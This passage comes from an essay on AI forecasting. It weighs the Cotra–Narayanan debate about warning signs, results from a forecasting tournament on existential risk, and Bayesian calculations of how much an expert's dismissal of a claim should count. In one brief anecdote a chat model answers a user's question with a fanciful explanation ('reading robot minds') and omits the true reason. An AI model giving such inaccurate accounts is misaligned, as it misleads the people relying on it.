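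The argument against intuition still holds, because it doesn't require models to be reliable. An explicit model is also easier to correct, because critics could find the faulty input and replace it, whereas no one knows which part to fix when a researcher's sense of absurdity fails. Sarma and colleagues think some inputs to forecasts, such as trends in computation and investment, are informative, but they also say the field has too few resolved forecasts to check its methods properly.

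### Would people see it coming?

Premise 3 would matter less if large changes came with plenty of warning, because researchers could then adjust their intuitions in time. Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025).

Narayanan thinks the outside world limits the pace of progress. An agent that books travel has to learn from mistakes made in real organisations, and people won't tolerate many expensive ones. He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, everyone expected such agents within a week because they overlooked obstacles such as reliability and cost. He also tests each new model by playing rock-paper-scissors with it in a chat and letting it go first. When he asks why he wins every time, it may suggest that he can read robot minds instead of pointing out that he sees its move first.

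Cotra worried that the learning could happen out of public view. A company might train its systems on games, code and its own internal work, and put only enough effort into products to keep investors interested. She imagined that after ten million practice runs on video games, a system might need only 10,000 examples to learn a lawyer's job, instead of ten million. People outside the company would have seen only mediocre assistants, so a system that could learn almost any job would surprise them.

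When she asked why he expected enough warning, Narayanan gave three reasons. He thinks progress is continuous by default, and that researchers can make it more continuous through good measurement. He added that without continuity, the case for costly precautions would have the same structure as a warning that aliens might land tomorrow. The third reason is a good one for wanting continuous progress, but it doesn't make continuous progress more likely. He described his view as "where my intuition is right now".

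They also disagreed about whether some abilities are possible at all. Narayanan doubted that "running a successful company" makes sense as an AI ability, because success means having an edge over competitors who could use the same AI. Cotra replied that people might still find that they can't compete unless they let AI make the decisions. Narayanan agreed that we are heading for such a world but expected it to take decades, so they ended up disagreeing about how soon it would arrive.

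Narayanan makes a more general claim of this sort in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor and published with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". No test score could show that this claim is wrong, so readers have to judge the reasons for it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and don't try to give probabilities.

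Cotra and Narayanan disagreed partly because they were asking about different events. Cotra was thinking about the first place where AI could cause enormous harm, and Narayanan about the point when it has transformed the whole economy. Regulated professions and cautious customers can delay that transformation for decades without delaying the danger.

Narayanan said a general assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights by 2025 or 2026 would greatly change his view. So would a useful real-world skill developed almost entirely in a laboratory, or proof that AI companies were letting their systems manage teams and move large sums of money. Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code as before is a step towards the internal data Cotra wanted as evidence, but it doesn't show how many decisions staff leave to the system.

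Cotra's own forecasts show that warning signs may not be enough. She was following METR's public measurements closely when she made her January 2026 forecasts, but she revised them on Planned Obsolescence within weeks. The measurements did give her a signal, as Narayanan would expect, but only after Claude Opus 4.6 was released.

*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) predicts that existing benchmarks will be saturated by 2028, but that AI systems will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. If this is right, high benchmark scores will remain a poor guide to practical performance, and experts who judge AI by only one of these measures will keep being surprised by the other.

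### From near questions to distant ones

The argument's conclusion covers claims about the distant future, but its evidence comes mainly from short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the short-range questions that had resolved, then compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

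The tournament gives no reason to prefer either the worried or the unworried forecasters, because the most accurate ones weren't much more or less worried than the rest. This doesn't show that the two sides are equally right, though.

The finding may also understate a real link. Accuracy varied little between the expert groups, and a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck. A noisy measurement shrinks any correlation:

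observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score)

Here reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. If reliability were a quarter (an invented figure), a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people.

The experts beat the superforecasters on the AI questions, and they also gave much higher estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Their better record is only weak support for those estimates, because it consists of four outcomes that probably share a cause, and predicting exam scores requires different knowledge from judging whether AI would kill everyone. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good substitutes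 for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The same caution applies to individuals. According to a summary of Cotra's January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 0.5% chance that humanity would irrecoverably lose control of AI that year. Her high rank in the AI Digest survey is very little evidence of that estimate's accuracy, because nothing on the survey resembled it.

This limits the case against intuition as well. Researchers underestimated MATH scores, but that doesn't establish that they are equally bad at judging whether AI will do most human work. Their intuition on such questions is mostly untested, which is a reason not to rely on it heavily but doesn't show that it is wrong. One intermediate test will come in 2030, when the tournament resolves a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters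 gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### What a dismissal is worth

The weight that an expert's disbelief deserves can be calculated from how often she dismisses true claims and how often she dismisses false ones. Suppose that a claim about AI has even odds of being true before anyone asks her. After she dismisses it,

P(true | dismissed) = P(dismissed | true) ÷ [P(dismissed | true) + P(dismissed | false)]

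If half of 200 such claims are true, an expert who dismisses 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones will dismiss 100 claims, of which 10 are true. Her dismissal therefore lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 10%. If she still dismisses 90% of the false claims but also 60% of the true ones, she will dismiss 150 claims, of which 60 are true, and her dismissal lowers the probability only to 40%.

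| True claims dismissed | False claims dismissed | Probability after a dismissal | Probability if she doesn't dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

As her dismissals become less reliable, they count less against the claim, and its probability rises back towards 50% but no higher. They would count in its favour only if she dismissed true claims more often than false ones, and no evidence suggests that AI researchers do. It is therefore a mistake to cite experts' past mockery as a sign that a bold prediction is right.

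The expert in the second row dismisses most of the claims she hears, but the last column shows that a claim she does not dismiss has an 80% chance of being true. We therefore learn more when a habitual sceptic finds nothing wrong with a forecast than when she rejects it.

Nobody knows researchers' actual rates. If we consider the first two rows equally likely to describe an expert, averaging them gives a 35% chance that the expert dismisses a true claim. A dismissal then lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 28%.

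Agreement among many experts can also mislead. If ten experts like the one in the second row independently dismissed a claim, its probability would fall from 50% to 1.7%. But researchers who learned from the same models, papers and conferences may all be reacting to the same experience. In the extreme case, their ten dismissals provide no more evidence than one, and the probability falls only to 40%.

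### Back to the Moorean reply

Suppose that the claim, which still has even odds, follows deductively from an argument's premises, and that those premises have a 45% chance of all being true. Suppose too that an expert's reaction depends only on whether the claim is true. If a reliable expert from the first row dismisses the claim, the chance that the premises are all true falls to 9%. The Moorean reply works in this case, and we can reasonably infer that at least one premise is false without knowing which.

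For an expert in the second row, the chance falls only to 36%. Her disbelief is weak evidence against the argument, so anyone who wants to reject it has to find a flaw in a premise.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) rejects the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, because he thinks its defenders have not supported their assumptions about growth. The record of surprised researchers gives no reason to discount an argument like his, since it doesn't rest on finding the conclusion incredible.

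Confident reactions to news deserve less weight. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some adopted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* questioned how reliable these converts' evidence could have been if one product release was enough to change their view of where AI was heading. The same question applies to people who became convinced of rapid progress because one model impressed them.

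The even odds in these examples also need justification. A claim may be improbable because nobody has given a good argument for it, like the claim that aliens will land tomorrow, and it remains improbable even if we discount the experts. If its probability starts at 2%, a dismissal by the less reliable expert would lower it to about 1.3%, and ignoring her would leave it at 2%.
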